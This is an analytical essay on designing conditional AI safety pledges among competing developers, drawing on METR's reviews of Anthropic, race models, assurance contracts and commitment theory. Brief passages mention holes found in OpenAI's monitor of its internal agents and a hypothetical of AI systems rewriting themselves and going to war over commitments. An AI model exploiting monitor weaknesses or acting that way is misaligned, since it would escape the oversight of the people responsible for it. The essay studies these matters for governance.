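METR published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November, and the reviewers had very different access for each. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the company was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Reviewers who see only a company's report can find flaws in its argument but not facts that the company left out or never noticed.

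For the two November reviews, METR had staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, a month before Amodei made his public promise. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. Working inside the company let METR compare Anthropic's private view of its own acceleration with its public statements, which no outsider could have done.

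Even so, the evaluators couldn't settle everything that a commitment might depend on:

- Readers can't check the main conclusion. METR saw key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but couldn't publish them. It did have the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so METR could at least tell readers how much they were taking on trust.
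- Nobody verified how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. If Anthropic had promised to spend a fixed share on safety, nobody outside could have told whether it was keeping the promise.
- METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica notes.
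- One member of the team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, and had received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

METR also acknowledges that criticising a company's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Bot Mutiny reports this alongside the job offer, and it may be the more serious problem. The job offer affects one person, whose work a colleague can review, but the whole organisation depends on access to companies.

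The measurement was also imprecise. METR estimated Anthropic's speedup at about two, right at the company's threshold, but wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Suppose a developer's true speedup is 1.8 and the error in an evaluator's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.3. The evaluator will then wrongly conclude that the developer has passed 2 about 25% of the time. Raising the required estimate to 2.5 cuts this to 1%, but a developer with a true speedup of 2.2 would then meet it only 16% of the time. A drafter could attach a less demanding response, such as a fuller report, to an estimate of 2 and keep the more demanding one for an estimate of 2.5.

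METR's staff at Anthropic can tell competitors whether Anthropic is careful, but Anthropic also needs evidence about those competitors to apply its own terms about rivals. It can get that evidence only if they admit evaluators too. OpenAI has let in METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, for three weeks. They found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents, as it stood in July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones affecting its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this.

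### When revealing capabilities sharpens a race

Better checking usually means that developers learn more about each other's progress, which doesn't always make them safer. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft hosted by GovAI, models two developers racing to build a transformative AI system. Each has a randomly drawn capability level and chooses how much to invest in safety. Investing more lowers the risk of a disaster that would hurt both, but it also lowers the developer's chance of winning.

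In the model, either nobody knows how capable anyone is, each developer knows only its own capability, or both capabilities are public. When they are public, developers that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, but those that discover they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead.

In an earlier model by Armstrong and colleagues (2016), public knowledge of capabilities was more dangerous than private knowledge. A developer's performance in that model is its capability minus its investment in safety, and the better performer always wins. If the leader has a capability of 10 and the laggard has 9 and drops all its safety work, the leader can invest just under 1 unit in safety and still win. If the laggard's capability were 4, the leader could invest almost 6. A developer that learns the race is close therefore has reason to invest less in safety.

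Emery and colleagues show that the finding depends on how *decisive* the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. In the 2016 model, any lead guarantees victory. When luck matters more, cutting corners improves a developer's chances less. Developers that know each other's capabilities then invest more in safety unless they are close together, whereas developers that don't know their relative position keep taking risks. Public knowledge of capabilities is therefore often safer in such races. The race is also more dangerous if the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster, partly because losers tend to have cut more corners and partly because each developer relies on the other to be careful.

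The draft's historical example is the Manhattan Project. Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged a delay for more calculations. Emery and colleagues attribute the choice of speed over safety partly to American uncertainty about Germany's progress. But in a footnote they cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war, and uncertainty about Germany's progress can't explain those risks.

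Before making disclosure a condition, a drafter has to judge how close the developers are and how much a small lead is worth. The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, which weighs against requiring disclosure. The value of a small lead is less clear. While the companies keep overtaking each other, a small lead is worth little and disclosure probably helps. If rivals could never catch up with the first company to fully automate its research, disclosure would be much riskier.

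What a developer has to disclose can also affect how its competitors behave. A competitor that learns about a company's safeguards may feel able to keep its own, whereas one that learns the company's latest capability scores may feel it has to hurry. An evaluator could see both but publish only the safeguards and whether the condition holds. This works better when the condition is a threshold for dangerous capabilities than when it is a lead large enough to pause. If the evaluator announces that the leader isn't far enough ahead to pause, the follower learns that the race is close, which is what makes it cut corners on safety.

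This makes Anthropic's stated reason for its redactions, to avoid speeding up other developers, look more reasonable. But METR published the finding that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, so competitors learned that they might be falling behind but not much about how Anthropic was keeping its models safe.

### An accord with audits and no penalty

Embedded evaluators can discover a broken promise, but they can't penalise anyone for it. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026, has the same gap. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and should ensure that the models don't hack other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work, and an independent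 external auditor or evaluator should also assess them. An independent board committee should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

This is a weak commitment to other companies on all three of the drafter's questions, though it is a reasonable way to run a company. Anthropic, which cites the accord in its October announcement, chose its own evaluators. Under the accord, auditors judge whether a company's controls work, which leaves more room for disagreement than a test with a pass mark. The auditors report to the company's own board, so a competitor may never hear about a failure unless the company lets them publish, as Anthropic does with METR. A company that breaks its word faces no fine and loses no privileges.

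President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, points out that the accord also refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for a tougher federal regime. Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

If one company breaks the accord and Congress responds with a strict law, the law will bind all six, punishing the five that kept their word along with the one that didn't. By Myerson's subtraction, the threat of regulation therefore gives each company little reason to be careful. A company that would welcome regulation might even prefer that somebody broke the accord. A penalty works better if it falls only on the company that broke its promise.

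### Punishing only broken promises

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) simulates such penalties. It starts from the short version of the AI race model described earlier, in which unsafe developers are one and a half times as fast as safe ones but risk a setback that wipes out their earnings.

With the researchers' example values, their formulas give the following average earnings per round for each developer.

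| Risk of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 51 | 69 | 137 |
| 50% | 51 | 39 | 76 |
| 90% | 51 | 8 | 15 |

At a 90% risk, safety prevails without enforcement. Enforcement is needed at 50%, where both developers would be better off if both were safe, but each can gain by rushing, so both rush. At 10%, both earn more by rushing, and in the model this is also the best outcome for society.

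An *unconditional sanction* punishes every unsafe developer, whether or not it promised to be safe. This helps when the risk is 50%, but at 10% it lowers welfare because a successful sanction leaves each developer with 51 instead of 69. Han and colleagues found the same loss in an earlier model in which developers punish each other. It was largest where punishing reduced the punisher's payoff only slightly and the target's payoff a lot. A regulator could avoid the loss by punishing only at intermediate levels of risk, but it would have to know the risk and the speed of development in advance, and with a new technology it usually doesn't.

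The alternative is to let each developer choose, before the race, whether to agree to be safe throughout. The agreement stands only if both accept. A developer can decline and rush without punishment, but if it agrees and then rushes, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

At a 10% risk, developers can decline the agreement, and nobody is punished for taking a risk worth taking. At 50%, a developer that declines earns 39 instead of 51, because others who would have agreed will be unsafe without an agreement. Signing and then cheating would earn 76 if nobody punished it, but the sanction cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5, so the cheat no longer wins. In the simulations, these commitments produced more safety than punishment alone at intermediate risk and avoided its over-regulation at low risk. Han and colleagues report good outcomes in every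 scenario of the short race, with either kind of punisher.

It still matters in practice who does the punishing. In one version, the developer that punishes slows from 1 to 0.7 but stays ahead of the cheat. In another, it loses a full unit of speed and stops. A company would hesitate to do that in a real race, and a competitor would know it. An institution that isn't racing, such as a regulator, doesn't have this problem.

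In these simulations, developers are strategies that spread through a population when they earn more, and nobody has tested the result on real companies. The model also assumes that everyone can tell who broke an agreement. With the error rates from the start of this section, a careful developer that signed would face a 46% chance of being wrongly punished in a year and might do better not to sign.

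The model counts only the developers' earnings as welfare, which is its largest problem when applied to AI safety. At a 10% risk, the two developers together earn about 37 more per round if both rush than if both are safe. A race in which both rush lasts about 67 rounds, so they gain about 2,400 in total, for a prize of 10,000. If each such race also carried a 10% chance of a disaster whose harm to everyone else exceeded about 2.4 times the prize, society would be better off if both developers were safe. A catastrophe from advanced AI could easily do more harm than that. The argument for leaving non-signers alone is therefore much stronger for ordinary AI products than for the AI models that worry people most, where the developer that refuses to promise anything may be the one that most needs a penalty.

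The White House accord obtained developers' signatures without attaching the sanction. In the model, a developer that signs on those terms and then cheats earns 76 against a rival that keeps its word.

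## Designs that reward restraint

A drafter can keep the trigger of a relaxation clause and change the response. Suppose a developer writes: "We will keep our safeguards at or above the level in the annex, whatever other developers do. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, we will send the regulator a documented case against it within 30 days." The first sentence sets a fixed floor. The second replaces the developer's own relaxation with a response that lowers the rival's payoff by 2, whether through a fine, a delayed product or lost customers.

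The table applies this to the two invented rivals from earlier. Rival 1 wants a lead, and rival 2 would welcome lower safeguards everywhere.

| | Care | Rushing, no clause | Rushing, relaxation clause | Rushing, redrafted clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival 1 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Rival 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Both rivals now choose care. The floor removes rival 2's reward, because the pledger no longer lowers its safeguards too. The penalty deters rival 1, which would otherwise rush and get 7.

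Anthropic's 2024 footnote took part of this approach, pairing lower safeguards with a promise to press the US government to regulate. The redraft keeps the appeal to the government but removes the provision for lower safeguards. It also focuses that appeal on the developer that rushed, since a new law for the whole industry would burden careful developers as much as careless ones.

The redraft threatens rival 1 less than the relaxation clause did, because it takes away 2 instead of 4. If falling behind reduced the value of care to rival 1 from 6 to 4, the relaxation clause would still deter it, but the redraft would not. The pledger would then be keeping its safeguards while a careless competitor took the lead, perhaps permanently. A regulator that needs a year to act can't do much about a race that ends in six months. The floor should therefore consist of safeguards the pledger can sustain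 even when it is losing. It will probably abandon any others, and a rival that expects this will treat the floor as a relaxation clause.

The penalty also has to be believable. If rival 1 thinks there is a chance *p* that the case will cost it 2, rushing is worth 7 − 2*p*, so it stays careful only if *p* is above 50%. False accusations raise that threshold. If a careful rival has a 20% chance of suffering the same penalty, care is worth only 5.6 and *p* has to exceed 70%. Making the relaxation clause more credible could give rival 2 a reason to rush, but making this threat more credible never does, so the drafter can aim to make the penalty for rushing certain.

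The pledger will file the case, since companies are usually willing to report a competitor. But it may file too many, and the regulator, knowing the motive, may discount them all. Evidence from an outside evaluator would help. The regulator also needs a law under which it can act, and the pledger cannot create one through the wording of its pledge.

### Matching a rival's better safeguards

A matching clause obliges the pledger to raise its safeguards when rivals raise theirs, which makes safeguards more valuable to those rivals. Suppose a safeguard would cost a rival $3 million and lower the risk from its own model by an amount worth $2 million to it. The rival won't adopt the safeguard if the pledger doesn't. If the pledger must match it, the rival gains another $2 million from the lower risk of the pledger's model, and the total benefit of $4 million exceeds the cost.

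This assumes that the rival cares about the total risk. A rival that wants to be known as the safest company may react the other way. Suppose the safeguard costs the rival 3 and brings in customers and recruits worth 4 while nobody else has it, but only 1 once the pledger has copied it. The rival then gains 1 without the clause and loses 2 with it. A promise to match any better safeguard could therefore discourage improvement, much as price-matching discourages price cuts. The drafter can reduce this effect by having the pledger match only after a delay, so that whoever goes first has time to profit.

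The wish to stand out does seem to motivate companies. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and is describing his own company's strategy, but if he is right, companies already match each other to some extent without any clause.

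Anthropic's policy contains a matching clause that applies to all its models. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has adopted a measure that reduces risk significantly more than Anthropic's own, and that it could implement the measure "at comparable (or lower) effort or cost", it promises "a significant effort" to meet or exceed that standard, but not necessarily to delay anything. Williams and Freund call this a valuable addition and encourage other companies to copy it.

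A promise to match a competitor's safeguard could mean little if it applies only when the costs are comparable. OpenAI's new monitoring in 2026 used about 20% extra computing power. A competitor with spare chips could copy it at little expense, while one short of chips would have to turn customers away. Their costs would be comparable if measured in chips, but not if measured in lost sales. A safeguard may also be much more expensive to add to a finished system than to build in from the start. A company that would rather not keep its pledge can usually find some measure on which its own cost is higher, and outsiders can't check the comparison because companies seldom publish what their safeguards cost.

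The drafter should choose in advance how to measure the safeguard's burden, for example by the share of computing power it uses. The clause could then make adoption the default by requiring the pledger to match the competitor's safeguard within six months, unless an outside evaluator agrees that the pledger's burden would be more than twice the competitor's.

Anthropic's stronger promise, to match careful competitors and delay if necessary, covers only "highly capable" models, and it is hard to tell whether its models have reached that level. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two of the company's documents. In a securities filing of 10 November, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. In the system card for its newest model, dated one day earlier, it tentatively judged that the model fell short. Zinner points out that both can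 be true, because the filing is about where the company expects its research to go. A competitor can conclude that the promise may soon apply, but it can't tell when.

### Pledges that wait for enough signatures

Matching clauses respond to something a rival has already done. An assurance contract lets everyone move together once enough of them have signed.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, explains the idea with a town that needs a dike six feet high to hold back a flood, where anything lower is useless. A townsperson who builds alone wastes effort worth 100. If the others build, a townsperson gets 900 for helping and 950 for staying at home. So both the fear of wasted effort and the temptation to free-ride give people a reason to stay at home.

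If the mayor promises to start work only when enough people have volunteered, nobody's work can go to waste. If he promises to start only when the whole town has volunteered, nobody can free-ride either. But the dike may still not get built, because someone who expects the others to stay at home gains nothing by volunteering. If volunteering takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, and everyone expects the others to stay at home, then everyone will.

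Tabarrok's *dominant assurance contract* adds a payment for failure. An organiser offers the same deal to *N* people:

- If fewer than *K* accept, the organiser pays each person who accepted a bonus *F*.
- If *K* or more accept, each of them pays a price *S*, and the organiser supplies something worth *V* to everybody.

Suppose *K* equals *N*, so that everyone has to accept, and *S* is less than *V*. Someone who accepts gets *F* if anybody else refuses and *V* − *S* if nobody does. Someone who refuses gets nothing in either case. Accepting is therefore best whatever the others do, which is why the contract is called "dominant". Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who pays $80 for a good worth $100 to him. He gains $20 if the contract succeeds and collects the bonus if it fails. If everyone reasons like this, they all accept and the organiser never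 pays a bonus.

In the earlier example, four developers would each gain 3 from a joint pause that requires all of them. A foundation could promise 1 to every signatory if the pause fails. Signing would then be worth 3 if all four sign and 1 otherwise, while refusing would be worth 0. The promise would also weaken a hold-out's bargaining position, because the other three would each lose 2 instead of 3 if it refused. It could demand at most 6 from them for its signature, down from 9.

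The bonus has to stay small. If the foundation set it at 5 each, three signatories would collect 15 from a failed pause, while all four together would gain only 12 from a successful one. The three could pay the fourth to refuse and share the difference, so the bonus would reward them for blocking the pause.

A greater difficulty is that the organiser has to know what the pause is worth to each developer. If one of the four would lose by pausing, it may refuse, and the foundation then pays the other three without getting the pause. Tabarrok also worked out what happens when people's valuations are private. In one example, where the group is large, valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the good costs nothing to produce, the contract that earns the organiser the most money still fails half the time. A foundation that doesn't need a profit could set easier terms, but *Scaling laws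 for dominant assurance contracts*, a LessWrong post, argues that these contracts can't raise much money when it is hard to identify many people who value the good above some minimum.

A bonus also wouldn't remove the antitrust obstacle that Felstead (2026) pointed out in Lawfare, which companies might face if they agreed on a pause.

#### Testing the bonus

Cason and Zubrickas (2017), in *Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses*, ran the first experiment on refund bonuses and found that people responded broadly as the theory predicts. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, then tested a version closer to a real campaign. Groups of ten students at Purdue University had two minutes to raise 300 experimental dollars for a project. They could pledge at any time and as often as they liked, and they saw each other's pledges immediately.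 The project was worth between 20 and 100 to each student, and students knew only their own value. The group's total value was always at least 469, so every project was worth funding. If the group missed the target, everyone got their pledges back, and in some versions they also got a 20% bonus.

| Bonus if the project failed | Projects funded | Average shortfall when a project failed |
|---|---|---|
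| None | 43.5% (74 of 170) | 86 |
| 20% of all pledges | 60.5% (133 of 220) | 29 |
| 20% of pledges made in the first minute | 67.0% (154 of 230) | 50 |

Both bonuses clearly helped, though the difference in success between them could be due to chance. The early bonus cost less, because students earned nothing extra for pledges in the second minute. It also led students to pledge sooner. Halfway through, groups with the early bonus had raised an average of 234 of the 300, against about 165 in the other two versions. Early pledges matter because groups without a bonus seldom recovered from a slow start, apparently because students took it as a sign that the others meant to free-ride.

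Tabarrok invented the contract, so he had an interest in its success, but whether a group reached 300 leaves little room for interpretation. Even with the better bonus, a third of these worthwhile projects failed, and success became rarer in later rounds. The stakes were also small, with students earning about $26 each. If a pause cost each of four AI developers $1 billion, a 20% bonus would be $200 million each, and a foundation would have to be ready to pay $600 million if exactly one refused.

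### Letting each party name its own number

An organiser who sets a single threshold may choose badly. A pledge that requires 200 signatures may fail even though 100 people would have gone ahead with 100. The *binary conditional contribution mechanism* lets each person choose a threshold. Everyone completes the sentence "I will contribute if at least *k* others do", and the organiser finds the largest group whose conditions all hold. If three of five people each require two others and the remaining two refuse, the three contribute.

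*Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) tested conditional offers on 195 people in Heidelberg, who played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, every player had 10 points to keep or invest, and each investment paid 6 points to everyone in the group. Someone who invested alone ended up with 6 points instead of 10, but if all five invested, they got 30 each. Some groups could make conditional offers, while others could only choose whether to invest.

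In one version everybody gained equally from the project. In another, each player had a 20% chance of being someone who gained nothing from it, and players didn't know which of the others were in that position.

| Average over the last ten rounds | Conditional offers | Invest or not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains, and everyone knows it | 93% | 60% |
| Some may gain nothing (rate among those who gain) | 81% | 53% |

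Conditional offers probably work because people can make them safely. A player who asks for at least one other contributor can't do worse than if nobody had contributed, because two contributors get 12 points each instead of 10. Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, call such risk-free offers "unexploitable". They prove that if players stick to these offers and keep adjusting them to do better, a group can settle only on efficient outcomes, where nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Only about half the offers in the 2015 experiment were unexploitable, so the proof doesn't fully explain how people play. But 14 of the 20 groups with conditional offers did settle, all on efficient outcomes.

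An efficient outcome can include a permanent free-rider. If four players contribute and the fifth never does, the four get 24 each and the fifth gets 34. The four would get only 10 each if they stopped, so they keep contributing. In an AI race, the free-rider might well be the most careless developer.

Groups with and without conditional offers contributed at similar rates in the early rounds, and the benefit appeared only as contributions declined in the groups without them. When some players might gain nothing, contributions broke down in the last rounds even with conditional offers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a pause that developers would attempt once. It is more encouraging for a commitment they would renew often, such as a waiting period after each new model, where a developer that asked for too much the first time could ask for less the next. In Heidelberg,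 however, a computer carried out every offer, so nobody could break a promise to contribute.

### A walkout by researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, posted on LessWrong in May 2026, proposes an assurance contract for the people who build frontier models. Researchers would promise to stop working on AI capabilities for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and refuse to do anything except safety research. The proposal lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as the likely labs, and leaves *K* and *N* open.

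A survey would first test whether researchers would sign any version of the pledge. If enough would, a website would collect real names and verify where people work. It would keep the names secret until the pledge took effect, but publish a running total for each lab under labels such as "Org. A". The author couldn't organise this and offered the idea to anyone who could.

Under this condition, no lab can hope to keep its own staff while the others lose theirs, because nobody walks out anywhere unless every lab reaches *N*. But the condition also makes success unlikely. If each of the seven labs had an independent 80% chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only 21% of the time. The author acknowledges that researchers in China may face more government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing a job. If that cut the chance at the two Chinese labs to 20% each, the chance of all seven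 succeeding would fall to 1.3%. If the condition covered only the other five labs, the chance would be 33%.

Leaving labs out also has a drawback, since they could catch up during a walkout. One commenter estimated that the labs he considered untrustworthy were two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long walkout would need people from xAI. He also suggested that progress might depend more on computing power than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it less. The author thought labs still needed their researchers but agreed that the opportunity might be closing.

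Using the same *N* for every lab could give larger labs an advantage in the race. If 100 capability researchers leave, a lab with 200 loses half of them, while a lab with 2,000 loses 5%. A percentage would be fairer, but the organisers would need to know how many capability researchers each lab has.

Keeping signatures secret until the pledge is triggered works like a refund, since a failed pledge should leave signatories no worse off. But the author admits to knowing no way to verify where signatories work without some risk of exposing them. A researcher who was exposed could lose their job, and one on an H-1B visa would then have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Fear of this discourages people from signing, as the walk to the town hall does in Tabarrok's example, but much more strongly. A cash bonus for signatories if the pledge fails could offset that fear, but it might also attract people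 who had no intention of walking out. The money would be better spent on a fund for signatories who lose their jobs, because it would go only to people who had kept the pledge or suffered for signing it.

The experiments suggest two changes to the website. Purdue's campaigns without a bonus seldom recovered from a slow start, so the organisers could keep the totals hidden until they reached a respectable size. They should also limit withdrawals. Students at Purdue couldn't take back a pledge, but the proposal would let researchers revoke theirs if their circumstances changed. Researchers would be strongly tempted to do so if they saw the public total approaching the trigger. Once every lab was, say, 90% of the way to the trigger, the organisers could stop allowing revocations, except by people who had left their lab.

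Each researcher could also choose their own *N* and *K*, as the Heidelberg players did. Someone willing to walk out for a month alongside 50 colleagues from each lab wouldn't have to wait for someone who wants 500.

The author expects the pledge to help even if it never takes effect, because many signatures would show that researchers are worried enough to make a sacrifice, and a low number would undermine the argument that the industry can regulate itself. The second claim is less convincing, because governments could also take a low number as evidence that researchers aren't very worried. Some clearly are. Axios quotes OpenAI's Leo Gao, who signed the July petition: "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." But signing a petition doesn't commit anyone to stop working.

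### Europe's offer on emissions

The best-known real offer of this kind comes from climate policy. In 2007 the European Union's leaders promised unconditionally to cut greenhouse gas emissions to 20% below their 1990 level by 2020. They offered to raise the cut to 30% if other developed countries committed to comparable cuts and the more advanced developing countries contributed adequately. The EU kept the offer in its December 2008 climate package and took it to the Copenhagen summit a year later.

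Several other governments brought conditional targets to Copenhagen. Japan offered to cut emissions to 25% below their 1990 level if all major economies joined a fair agreement. Australia offered a cut of between 5% and 25%, depending on what others did. The United States offered a cut to about 17% below its 2005 level, subject to a law that the Senate never passed. The conference produced no binding treaty. The EU judged that nobody had met its condition and stayed at 20%.

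People who think the offer helped point to the other conditional targets, and to the pressure that a large bloc's example put on governments that had promised nothing. Sceptics reply that those governments had their own reasons for acting, and that the higher targets never took effect because each government was waiting for the others. The extra ten percentage points came to a little over 1% of world emissions, which was unlikely to change US or Chinese policy. The EU also hadn't defined "comparable" precisely, and some of its members opposed going to 30%. The disagreement is unlikely to end, because nobody can know how the Copenhagen summit would have gone without the European offer.

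The sceptics seem closer to the truth about its effect on the largest emitters. In the experiment by Helland, Hovi and Sælen, a leader's conditional promise could help if it was credible and made a difference to the others, and the EU's promise was doubtful on both counts. The recession had already taken EU emissions to about 17% below their 1990 level by 2009. They were about 24% below it in 2019 and 31% below it in 2020, when the pandemic also reduced them. Other countries eventually got roughly the higher cut without doing anything in return.

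Some environmentalists also thought the EU had held back cuts it could easily afford so it would have something to offer. In 2010 the European Commission estimated that, after the recession, a 30% cut would cost only about €11 billion a year more than it had originally expected a 20% cut to cost.

Still, the offer was well designed in one respect that matters for AI, because the condition could only raise the EU's effort above a minimum. When the condition wasn't met, the EU went ahead with the 20% cut, and no country had gained by polluting more.

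### What conditional promises can achieve in theory

Game theorists have shown that conditional commitments can sustain cooperation even between strangers who meet once. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz has each player submit a computer program that decides for it and can read the other player's program before acting. Suppose two developers have rival 1's payoffs, and a developer that is careful while the other rushes gets a payoff of 1. Each submits this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, be careful. Otherwise, rush."

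The two programs match, so both developers are careful and each gets a payoff of 6. A developer that submits any other program makes its rival's program rush, and gets 3 at most. Neither gains by switching, although each would do better by rushing if they had to choose without the programs. This result doesn't depend on repeated interaction, reputation or outside enforcement.

*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, generalises this to voluntary commitments that depend on each other. Such commitments can become circular, with each one's action depending on the other's. The paper constructs a set of commitments that avoids this, and proves that in a two-player game, voluntary commitments can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself alone. In the example, that minimum is 3, so the outcome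 where both players are careful qualifies.

Commitments can also sustain many worse outcomes. For example, one developer could be careful all the time while the other rushes half the time. The careful one would average 3.5 and the other 6.5, and commitments can sustain this because 3.5 is still more than 3. The theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that the parties will choose it, or on what terms.

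Written pledges also lack most of what makes the programs work. A program can read all of the other program's code, whereas a company reads a policy with vague terms like "significant" and "comparable", and reports from which the other company has removed the most sensitive parts. Tennenholtz's simplest program would fail to recognise a partner whose code differed by a single comma. Human readers can overlook such small differences, but that flexibility also lets them disagree about whether two policies match.

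The programs condition on each other's text, which determines what each player does. A pledge usually conditions on conduct, which the pledger has to infer from imperfect evidence, and this leads to false alarms. The theorem also covers only two players, while an AI race has more.

Perhaps most importantly, a company can change its mind after making a commitment, whereas a submitted program runs as written. When Anthropic's board changes the company's policy, the company must publish the new version by the day it takes effect, so a competitor could get no advance notice. Writing a pledge into a company's charter makes it somewhat harder to drop, but directors and shareholders can usually amend the charter too. Any developer could make a modest improvement immediately by adding a notice period. If a floor can't fall until six months after the company announces the change, competitors can rely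 on it for those six months.

### The rush to commit first

Because commitments can sustain so many outcomes, each party would like to commit early to the one it prefers. *The Commitment Races problem*, an essay about advanced AI systems that could rewrite themselves to keep a promise, explains why this is dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve, but if both do this at the same moment, they crash.

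The same incentive makes parties commit before they have thought enough. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each gains by binding itself while the others can still adapt. In the essay's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of a fair bargain differ slightly, so each regards the other's reasonable demand as bullying, and they end up at war. The essay says this isn't certain to be a big problem.

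Companies and governments are less exposed because they can usually back down, but they can still do some damage. Suppose two developers would gain a total of 10 from a joint pause, and before talks begin each publicly insists on terms that give it at least 6. No agreement can satisfy both. Each might privately accept 5, but whoever backs down first looks weak to its investors or voters. Two governments do much the same thing when one announces that it will pause only if it keeps its lead and the other announces that it will pause only on equal terms.

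A drafter can avoid most clashes between rivals' commitments by committing early only to the minimum the pledger will do whatever happens. This minimum demands nothing of a rival, so it can't conflict with the rival's own minimum, and publishing it early gives others longer to rely on it. Demands about who stops first, or how much of a lead each party keeps, can wait until the parties have talked. If a pledger has to announce such a demand in advance, it should set an expiry date, so that incompatible demands lapse without either side having to back down.
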